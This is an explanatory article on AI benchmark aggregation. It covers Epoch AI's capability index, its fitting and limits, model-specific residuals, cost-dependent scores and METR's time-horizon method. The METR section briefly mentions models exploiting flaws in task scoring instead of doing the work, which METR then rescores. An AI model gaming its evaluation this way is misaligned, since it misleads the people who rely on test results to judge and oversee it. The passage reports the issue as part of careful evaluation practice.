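| o1 (high reasoning) | 2.28 | 75% | 5% |
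| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |
| Invented later model | 3.20 | 99% | 69% |

On the easier test, GPT-5's capability exceeds the difficulty by 0.65. Multiplying that by four gives 2.6, and σ(2.6) is 93%. GPT-4's capability is 0.40 below the difficulty, which gives σ(−1.6), or 17%.

From GPT-4 to o1, scores on the easier test rise by 58 points, while scores on the harder test rise by only 5, which could easily be mistaken for noise. From GPT-5 to the invented model, scores on the easier test can rise by at most 6 points, while scores on the harder test rise by 49. The same steady rise in C produces both patterns in the equation.

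The calculation also works backwards, so a model that scores p on a test has a capability of D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α. GPT-5's 93% on the easier test and 20% on the harder one both give a capability of about 2.65. With real scores, the estimates differ somewhat from test to test, so the method uses the capability that best fits all the scores together.

Scores near the maximum are poor evidence of capability because a small change in score implies a large change in capability. On a test with a slope of 4, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.01 units of capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.18 units. At the rate of progress that the paper estimates for leading models, the first rise would take about a week and the second almost four months. One mislabelled question in a hundred could therefore make a large difference to a capability estimate based on a saturated test alone.

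### How shared models link the tests

Nobody knows in advance how difficult each benchmark is, so the method has to estimate both the difficulties and the models' capabilities from the same scores. It can do this because some models have scores on several benchmarks.

Suppose models X and Y take one test, and models Y and Z take another. Both tests have a slope of 4. X scores 17% on the first test and Y scores 50%, which puts Y 0.40 units above X. On the second test, Y scores 20% and Z scores 50%, which puts Z 0.35 units above Y. Z must be 0.75 units above X, even though they took no test in common. Y's results also show that the second test is 0.35 units harder than the first.

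An error in one link of a chain like this affects every comparison that depends on it. If Y's developer had prepared Y for the first test and raised its score there from 50% to 80%, Y would appear to be 0.75 units above X instead of 0.40. Z would then appear 1.10 units above X, even though Z had not changed. A real collection of scores has many such links, so one inflated result distorts the scale much less. But if the scores of all the models that connect old tests with new ones are distorted in the same way, adding more such models won't remove the distortion.

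For this reason the researchers left out every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed the rule, most capability estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low ones.

### Why someone has to choose the zero and the unit

The scores can't completely determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D the same, so the predictions don't change. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes doesn't change them either. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and degrees of different sizes.

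The paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 2.65 has no meaning apart from that convention, so the researchers suggest using the gaps between familiar models for comparison. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half that far above GPT-4.

The ECI sets its scale by fixing the scores of two models rather than a benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the first anchor is the June 2024 release, which scores 1.81 in the paper, the 20-point gap equals 0.84 units on the paper's scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. The conversion works well for other models. For example, OpenAI's o3 scores 2.51 in the paper, which converts to 146.7, close to the 147.1 in a mid-2026 list from Epoch AI.

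Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the equation, this means that a given gain in capability multiplies the ratio of a model's right answers to its wrong ones by a fixed factor on any one benchmark, wherever the model starts. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, that ratio grows about 67-fold on each of the invented tests above. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index.

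Which gains in capability count as equal therefore depends on the shape of the curve. The researchers also tried straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%, and these fitted the data about as well as the smooth curve (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864). On the smooth curve, going from 85% to 95% takes about three times the gain in capability of going from 50% to 60%, while on a straight line the two gains are the same. The choice of shape matters less when a model has results on several tests of suitable difficulty, because both shapes are nearly straight in the middle. Even so, the order of the models is more reliable than the exact distances between them.

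### The data and the fit

The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, ranging from MMLU and GSM8K to FrontierMath. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. The researchers could not have taken a plain average without discarding most of the models or most of the benchmarks.

The fit started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard program then adjusted these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on extreme values. WinoGrande fixes two of the 255 values (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes), so the program had to find 253. The calculation takes a few seconds.

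On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, so the single capability number explained about four fifths of the variation. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average was 0.71. That is a good fit for such a simple equation, though the method used these same scores to estimate the capabilities. Some models could still do much better in one field than the scale predicts.

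The calculation doesn't use release dates, yet the estimated capabilities rise steadily over time. Among models that set a new record when they came out, the rise was 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The main analysis covers only data from 2023 onwards, because earlier results are sparse. Including the older data lowered the rate to 0.42 units a year.

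In the longer series, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, at about 1.0 unit compared with 0.6, although many people found it less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the improvement less noticeable. They also warn that their estimates for the oldest models are unreliable, so GPT-3 may be misplaced on the scale.

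A common scale makes some calculations possible that single benchmarks don't allow. One is how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same capability. The researchers used the equation

C = k log F + b

where F is the computation used in training, k is the gain in capability from using more of it, and b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the computation needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold each year. But each family had only four models, and the estimates ranged from no saving at all to a fiftyfold one. The scale made the question answerable in principle, but with so few suitable models the answer is very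 rough.

### How the present index differs

The ECI keeps the paper's equation but now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Alexander Barry (2026) explains that the method for estimating the values also changed, to give better-justified uncertainty ranges and allow direct comparisons between models.

The original method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. The Bayesian method estimates how plausible many different sets are, given the scores. A model's ECI is the mean of its plausible values, and its 90% credible interval excludes the lowest 5% and highest 5% of them.

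Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it is informative over a much shorter range. For a model with an ECI of 174, the equation predicts more than 99% on ARC-AGI and about 91% on WeirdML.

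The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, so a surprising result on a noisy benchmark has less influence on a model's ECI than an equally surprising result on a consistent one. The amount of noise allowed also depends on the expected score. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the prediction by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, the method allows for misses of about 4 points at 95%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative about capability. It then uses all of the model's scores, including those outside that range.

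Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by definition, so they have no uncertainty under this method. Every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to those two.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The table adds some older models from the mid-2026 list, whose scores Epoch AI calculated with the earlier method.

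| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | November 2024 | 129 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Mixing the two methods does little harm here because, as Bogaart and colleagues note, the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The change also makes close comparisons clearer, since Epoch AI can now give the probability that one model is more capable than another. The probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable is 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking that put Astra one place above Opus would hide that the evidence for this order is fairly weak. Both probabilities depend on the equation being right,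 so they leave out the possibility that a single number is the wrong way to describe the models.

A model's published ECI value can change even when the model stays the same. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had put Astra at 166, three points below its November value. Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new scores for some models can shift the values of others. In this case, the method had also changed. Anyone quoting an ECI value should therefore give its date, and trends should be drawn only from values in the same edition.

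### Does the choice of benchmarks decide the result?

A combined scale can't measure abilities that none of its benchmarks test. The researchers concede that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful work. Epoch AI also leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings, because the equation needs a score between 0 and 1.

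To see how much the trend depended on particular tests, the researchers dropped random groups of benchmarks and repeated the analysis 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual tests. But if the full set has too few tests of some kind of work where progress is slow, dropping parts of it at random won't reveal that.

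The researchers also answer that their method is flexible. Anyone who distrusts the selection can apply the same equation to a different set of benchmarks, as long as enough models have been tested on several of them, or give more weight to the ones they find relevant. This is an advantage over a fixed average, but it also means that two careful people can arrive at different scales.

An index built from well-known tests is especially vulnerable to benchmark chasing. To look for it, the researchers split recent benchmarks into nine that at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported and ten that none of them had. If developers had been training for the tests they report, or reporting selectively, models should look more capable on the reported benchmarks.

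They did, but only by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the usual rate. When the researchers divided the benchmarks at random instead, differences of that size were fairly common (the average p-value was 0.22). The result makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for these benchmarks, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate one. A public report is also only a rough sign that a developer trained for a test, and preparing for a famous test could raise scores on an obscure one in the same format.

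Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models optimize them for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index may understate closed models' lead over open ones.

### Should a test count once or twice?

The method counts each benchmark's average score as one data point, whether the benchmark has thousands of questions or a few dozen. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both, it would have about twice the influence, even though the models had answered no extra questions. MMLU has 57 subjects, so it would outweigh almost everything else if each subject were entered separately.

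A collection of benchmarks can give one field extra weight without anyone intending it. Several tests of competition mathematics, for example, are almost one large test split into parts. Including them all gives mathematics more weight than a field with a single benchmark, and no table of weights shows this. Artificial Analysis at least publishes its percentage weights, so readers can object to them.

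The researchers acknowledge the problem and say they used averages because results for individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks, and they preferred a wide range of tests to a more exact treatment of a few. They recommend collecting question-level results and adapting the method to them. The split would then no longer change the result, because the same answers would count the same however they were grouped. Long tests would also have more influence than short ones, and someone would still have to decide whether that is desirable.

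### Why new tests look harder than they are

When a test is new, most models score close to zero on it, which makes its difficulty hard to estimate. On a test with a slope of 4, the equation predicts that GPT-4 would score 0.4% if the difficulty is 3.0 and 0.05% if it is 3.5. A test with a few hundred questions is too short to distinguish these two scores. GPT-5 would score 20% in the first case and 3% in the second, so the difficulty only becomes clear once a model about as strong as GPT-5 takes the test.

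The researchers think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and they report much wider uncertainty for them. Results from later models supply the missing evidence, so each new calculation can correct the estimate. But the uncertainty is greatest at the top of the scale, where people most want to know the answer. A claim that the hardest current test is a certain number of points beyond the best model deserves less confidence than a comparison between two models from last year.

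The equation assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100%, but faulty questions keep the real maximum lower on tests such as MMLU. A model that has reached that maximum therefore looks as if it could still improve. The equation also assumes that a weak enough model would score 0%, but guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice tests. The researchers describe both assumptions as simplifications. Including harder tests reduces the error for strong models, because their estimated capability then depends mainly on those tests.

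### Scores from different harnesses

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, using one consistent setup for each. For the others, it collects results from developers, benchmark makers and independent leaderboards, which often use different harnesses for different models. The harness can affect a score a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The equation has no term for the harness, so a better harness makes the model look more capable.

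The researchers excluded results from the many agent harnesses built specially for SWE-bench Verified, since these would give an unrepresentative estimate of a model's capability. When they had several results for the same model under different settings, they used the highest. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do at its best, but it slightly favours models that have been tested more often, as private testing on Chatbot Arena does.

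Developers may also publish only their good results. Epoch AI says that relying on developers alone could bias the index, and that it counters this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. This works better for a model when more of its scores come from these sources. Epoch AI had itself run only five of the benchmarks in the paper.

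## What does a combined score leave out?

A combined scale gives each model one number that predicts its score on every benchmark. Statisticians call the gap between the actual and predicted scores a residual. If the scale predicts 47% on a test and the model scores 57%, the residual is +10 points.

Some residuals are only noise, caused by lucky guesses on a short test, for example. A model that beats its prediction on one coding test by luck should be no more likely than any other model to do so on the next. Unlike noise, the hypothetical residuals below, in percentage points, follow a pattern.

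| Model | Coding test 1 | Coding test 2 | Visual test 1 | Visual test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, older model | +8 | +6 | −7 | −5 |
| Company A, newer model | +5 | +9 | −6 | −8 |
| Company B, older model | −6 | −7 | +5 | +8 |
| Company B, newer model | −7 | −8 | +8 | +5 |

Changing the models' capability numbers can't remove these errors. A higher number for one of company A's models would raise all four of its predictions, which would help on the coding tests and hurt on the visual ones. A second number for each model would solve the problem. Suppose this number is +1 for A's models and −1 for B's, and each prediction rises by about 7 points times the number on the coding tests and falls by the same amount on the visual tests. No error in the table would then exceed about 2 points. A pattern in the errors is therefore a sign that the models differ in more than one way.

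### Where Claude and Gemini miss the prediction

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a single number, which predicted too low a score on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, where models work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and less for images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse.

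A residual can also have causes other than skill. One company's models may have run in a better harness, but that is unlikely to explain the result on SWE-bench Verified, because Epoch AI ran the test itself with a consistent setup. A model may have seen the answers, but OpenAI's audit found signs of this in Claude, Gemini and its own models, so exposure doesn't obviously explain why Claude beat the prediction and Gemini fell short of it.

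### The "Claudiness" component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for such patterns across all the scores behind the ECI. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

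Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. He used each model's best result across its reasoning settings. Many scores were still missing, so he estimated them from the five most similar models.

The largest component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the listed benchmarks, they ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond. A model scores high on this component by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks.

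The next component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data, and the rest looked like noise. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the two largest components together explain most of the variance. The table shows the benchmarks that count most in the second-largest component.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office jobs in a simulated company | +0.42 |
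| OSUniverse | Using desktop software | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Understanding physical situations in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if, compared with other models of similar general capability, it is better at long computer tasks and worse at vision and mathematics. Burnham showed the list to a colleague, who recognised it as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The pattern may be somewhat exaggerated, because Burnham filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, and models from one company tend to resemble each other.

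Burnham distinguishes a "deep" world, where there is a single underlying ability, from a "contingent" one, where developers have to improve many separate abilities. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

Anthropic's models have since caught up in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5 and below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5. Repeating the analysis with today's models might produce quite a different second component. The change fits either of Burnham's worlds, since Anthropic may have trained its models heavily on mathematics, or gains in other areas may have carried over.

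### How large are the differences now?

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Each index keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math-ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

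In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* found that most generations of Claude were better at software engineering than their general ECI suggested. Their weakness in math may have been shrinking, since the Math-ECIs of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ECIs. By September, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general ECI but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Astra's Math-ECI was 170, a record at the time.

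These gaps of 3 or 4 points between a model's general and specialised values are modest. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where the general index predicts 50%, an extra 3 points of capability would raise the expected score to 57%. The record on the general index rose by 24 points in the fifteen months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, so 3 or 4 points amount to two or three months of progress. But the leading models are so close that a small specialisation is enough to change which one comes first. The specialised values are noisier than the general ones, because Epoch AI calculates them from as few as two benchmarks.

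Correlations between benchmarks also suggest that specialisation is limited. Among 17 benchmarks with enough models in common, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. If mathematics and programming were unrelated abilities, the correlation across categories would be much lower.

The specialised indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in programming. If every new model improved twice as much in mathematics, the general index would give mathematics tests steeper slopes, and the Math-ECI would use those slopes. The steeper slopes would account for the extra progress, so both indices would rise at about the same pace.

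Even a single benchmark's overall score can hide changes in opposite directions. On AA-Briefcase, a test of business projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 90 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at analysis but worse at presenting its work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 almost tied on the same test, at 1,694 and 1,685 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but Fable scored higher on analysis (2,025 to 1,980) and Opus scored higher on presentation (1,572 to 1,495). A customer who needs a polished document might prefer Opus, but couldn't learn this from the overall scores.

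### Why people don't fit on the scale

Language models differ much less from one another than they do from people. Suppose a person scores 95% on visual puzzles and 25% on doctoral-level science questions, while a model scores 20% on the puzzles and 85% on the science questions. On a single scale, a score is above 50% when capability exceeds difficulty and below 50% when it falls short. The science test must therefore be harder than the puzzles to fit the person's scores, but easier to fit the model's. No choice of capabilities, difficulties and slopes can fit both sets of scores.

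A 2026 extension of the ECI avoids this contradiction by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The researchers who built it included nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts, and fitted them together with the AI models. The equation has the form

expected score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, and each a, called a loading, is how much that ability counts on the benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score from guessing. On an exam with four options per question, g is 0.25, so a test-taker whose weighted abilities add up to the difficulty should score 62.5%. Because the equation adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a test requires all its skills at once, but the calculation didn't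 converge.

Finding four abilities is difficult with so little data. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six per test-taker, and many different sets of abilities fitted them equally well. The researchers therefore added two assumptions:

- Experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at every skill, and a committee is at least as good as its members.
- Each new model in a family is probably better than the one before it, and the expected improvement grows with the time between releases.

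Repeated calculations produced two different sets of skills without these two assumptions, but always produced the same four skills with them. The researchers named each skill after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people but below experts |
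| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled non-experts |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, as leading models have no scores on the typical tests |

The results for science and fluid intelligence should both be treated with some caution. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6%, compared with 81.2% for experts and 22% for skilled non-experts, who did worse than guessing. But the researchers think such tests measure knowledge of facts from a whole field more than the ability to do science. The fluid intelligence result is probably out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra has since come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2. It was uncertain even in August, when the best models still scored below the average person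 in four of the ten calculations.

The four-skill version predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single scale did, with a lead of about 1,000 points (uncertainty 33) on the researchers' measure of predictive accuracy. The two assumptions accounted for only about 107 of those points, so most of the advantage came from having four skills. But the comparison included people and tests that people find easy, which a single scale is bound to predict badly. The result doesn't show how much four skills would help for language models alone, where Zhu's three factors improved predictions only slightly.

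Other tasks may require further skills. The November robot test is unlike any typical benchmark of the four skills. All nine language models earned full marks in it for steering the robot through a warehouse. But Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once, even though the testers had told them it was fragile. Most people would find it far easier to carry a dish than to do the mathematics problems these models can solve.

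### Scores depend on spending

Models usually score higher when they can spend more money, time or tokens on a task. In a 2026 note on ways to measure ability, METR treats a score as a curve, s(x), where x is the amount spent. A single score describes the model well if the curve flattens early, but if the curve keeps rising, the score depends on how much the tester lets the model spend.

Two such curves can cross. METR expects that on most tasks today, AI agents do better than people on small budgets and people do better on large ones. The curves of two models can also cross. In an invented example, model P scores 40% with $1 per task and gains 5 points each time the budget doubles, while model Q starts at 25% and gains 10.

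| Budget per task | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 25% |
| $2 | 45% | 35% |
| $4 | 50% | 45% |
| $8 | 55% | 55% |
| $16 | 60% | 65% |
| $32 | 65% | 75% |

A tester who allows $2 per task will find P ahead by 10 points, while one who allows $32 will find Q ahead by 10, and both will be correct. Comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score has the same problem, because the ranking depends on the score chosen. P reaches 50% for $4 and Q for about $5.70, but Q reaches 65% for $16 while P needs $32.

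METR describes a way to get back to one number by subtracting the cost from the value of the result. That number depends on how much each user values the result. Suppose a user values each percentage point at 50 cents. Among the budgets in the table, P's best net value is $21, from a score worth $25 at a cost of $4. Q's best is $19.50, at a cost of $8, so this user should choose P. For a user who values each point at $2, P's best net value is $104 and Q's is $118, so that user should choose Q.

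A one-point gain can also be worth more at some parts of the scale than at others. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because at 100% a user no longer has to check for failures.

A model's score on a published index can depend on how much is spent running it. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels of effort. The model scored 58 on the firm's Intelligence Index at the lowest level, producing 13.1 million tokens, and 66 at the highest, producing 143.7 million. At the second-highest level, it scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task. The highest level cost $1.04 more per task, an increase of 38% for one additional point.

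Which model ranks first can depend on the effort level. In November, Mowshowitz noted that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index at maximum effort but tied with its closest rivals at 62 at the next level down. Because the ECI uses each model's highest available score, it is less useful to someone choosing a model on a fixed budget.

The budget also affects measured progress. METR sees some reason to believe that new models improve most at high budgets, reaching scores that older models could hardly have reached at any budget. A benchmark with a small fixed budget would miss part of that improvement. Testers sometimes choose a small budget because the best models would all score near the maximum with a larger one.

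The curve depends on the control software as well as the model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra or its successor directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, the arms succeeded in five of ten attempts at an average AI processing cost of $164.34. With better software and the same model, they succeeded in all ten at $12.72.

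### Skills that no test covers

Residuals can only reveal skills that at least one benchmark in the collection measures. The ECI's general collection, for example, contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a model could be exceptionally good at breaking into computers without its residuals showing it. Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to calculate a separate Cyber ECI.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that adding tests can never make a collection complete. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. After many rooms of oddly sorted objects, he reaches a door marked "everything else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare this museum with benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures,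 and GLUE, which researchers had treated as measures of overall progress in vision and language. Any dataset is a limited selection that particular people made for particular purposes, so good results on it support claims about similar tasks but not about general ability.

The objection also applies to a combined index, because forty limited tests are still a limited selection. It is strongest against claims that a high score proves general intelligence and weaker against practical uses, because an index doesn't need to cover everything if it predicts the results its users care about. For example, a software company can give more weight to coding tests and check whether the index predicts which model its programmers find most useful.

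Epoch AI ran such a check on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, with an average of 65%. Both had also topped the ECI in September, so the index was a good guide to which models would do best.

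The ECI, a combined score, was a poor guide to whether models would meet the standard for an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard, including the two that led the ECI in November. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because test makers often design benchmarks to separate new models from older ones rather than to compare them with people, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Another reason they suggest is that developers sometimes train models for the tests.

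This evidence comes from one small research institute, and other employers might find a different gap. The practical defence of an index also works only if users know in advance what they want to predict. A company can check an index against its own work, but a government has no similar check for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

An index also depends on the construct validity of its benchmarks, which is how well each one measures the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that many are meant to measure broad qualities, such as reasoning or safety, whose definitions are vague or disputed. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical methods to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a difference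 in scores could be due to chance.

Many tests also measure more than one thing. A model may solve a logic puzzle and still fail because the test requires the answer in a complicated format. Bean and colleagues recommend that test makers precisely define the skill they are testing, separate it from unrelated demands and report the uncertainty of their results.

Combining benchmarks reduces errors that differ from test to test, but not errors that the tests share. If most of the tests are multiple choice, for example, practice with that format can raise the index even when capability hasn't changed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such practice matters on MMLU. An error that affects every test equally leaves no pattern in the residuals, so the only way to find it is to test the same skill in a different form.

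## Can task length serve as a common unit?

An ECI score of 150 is meaningful only to people who know that Epoch AI gave that score to GPT-5. METR's time horizon uses a unit people already understand, the time a skilled person needs for a task. All work takes time, so a model's horizon in programming could in principle be compared with its horizon in law or cookery. This comparison requires that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and that an hour-long task in one field is about as hard for them as an hour-long task in another.

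### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. The first set, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay that criticises the measure, describes the set's three parts. Sixty-six tasks were single steps that take people a few seconds, such as completing one word of code. Another 97 were larger jobs, from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to setting up a web server. The other seven were machine learning problems that take hours, such as turning GPT-2 into a chatbot.

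METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. For 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 set, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

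Next, the model attempts every task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them. They then fit this curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the model's predicted chance of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the one used for the ECI, except that the logarithm of human time replaces a difficulty estimated from the scores. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

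For an invented model with an α of 3.6 and a β of 0.6, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 86% |
| 16 minutes | 77% |
| 32 minutes | 65% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 35% |
| 256 minutes | 23% |

A later model with the same β and an α of 4.2 would have a horizon of 128 minutes. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The first model's 80% horizon is only 13 minutes.

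### What a two-hour horizon means

An AI's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, though many people take it to be how long the AI can work on its own. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, for example, describes METR as testing how long AI systems can autonomously handle difficult tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours. A model can also run all night and still have a short horizon if it solves nothing difficult.

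A model also can't extend its horizon by doing many small jobs. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 50% is also easy to misread. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if GPT-5 failed a two-hour task, a user could not count on it succeeding after a few more tries.

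The human in the comparison is a newcomer to the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the code well might finish METR's two-hour task much sooner. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the difference at up to a factor of ten.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean people can hand over every task shorter than that, because some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon with its present method, because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

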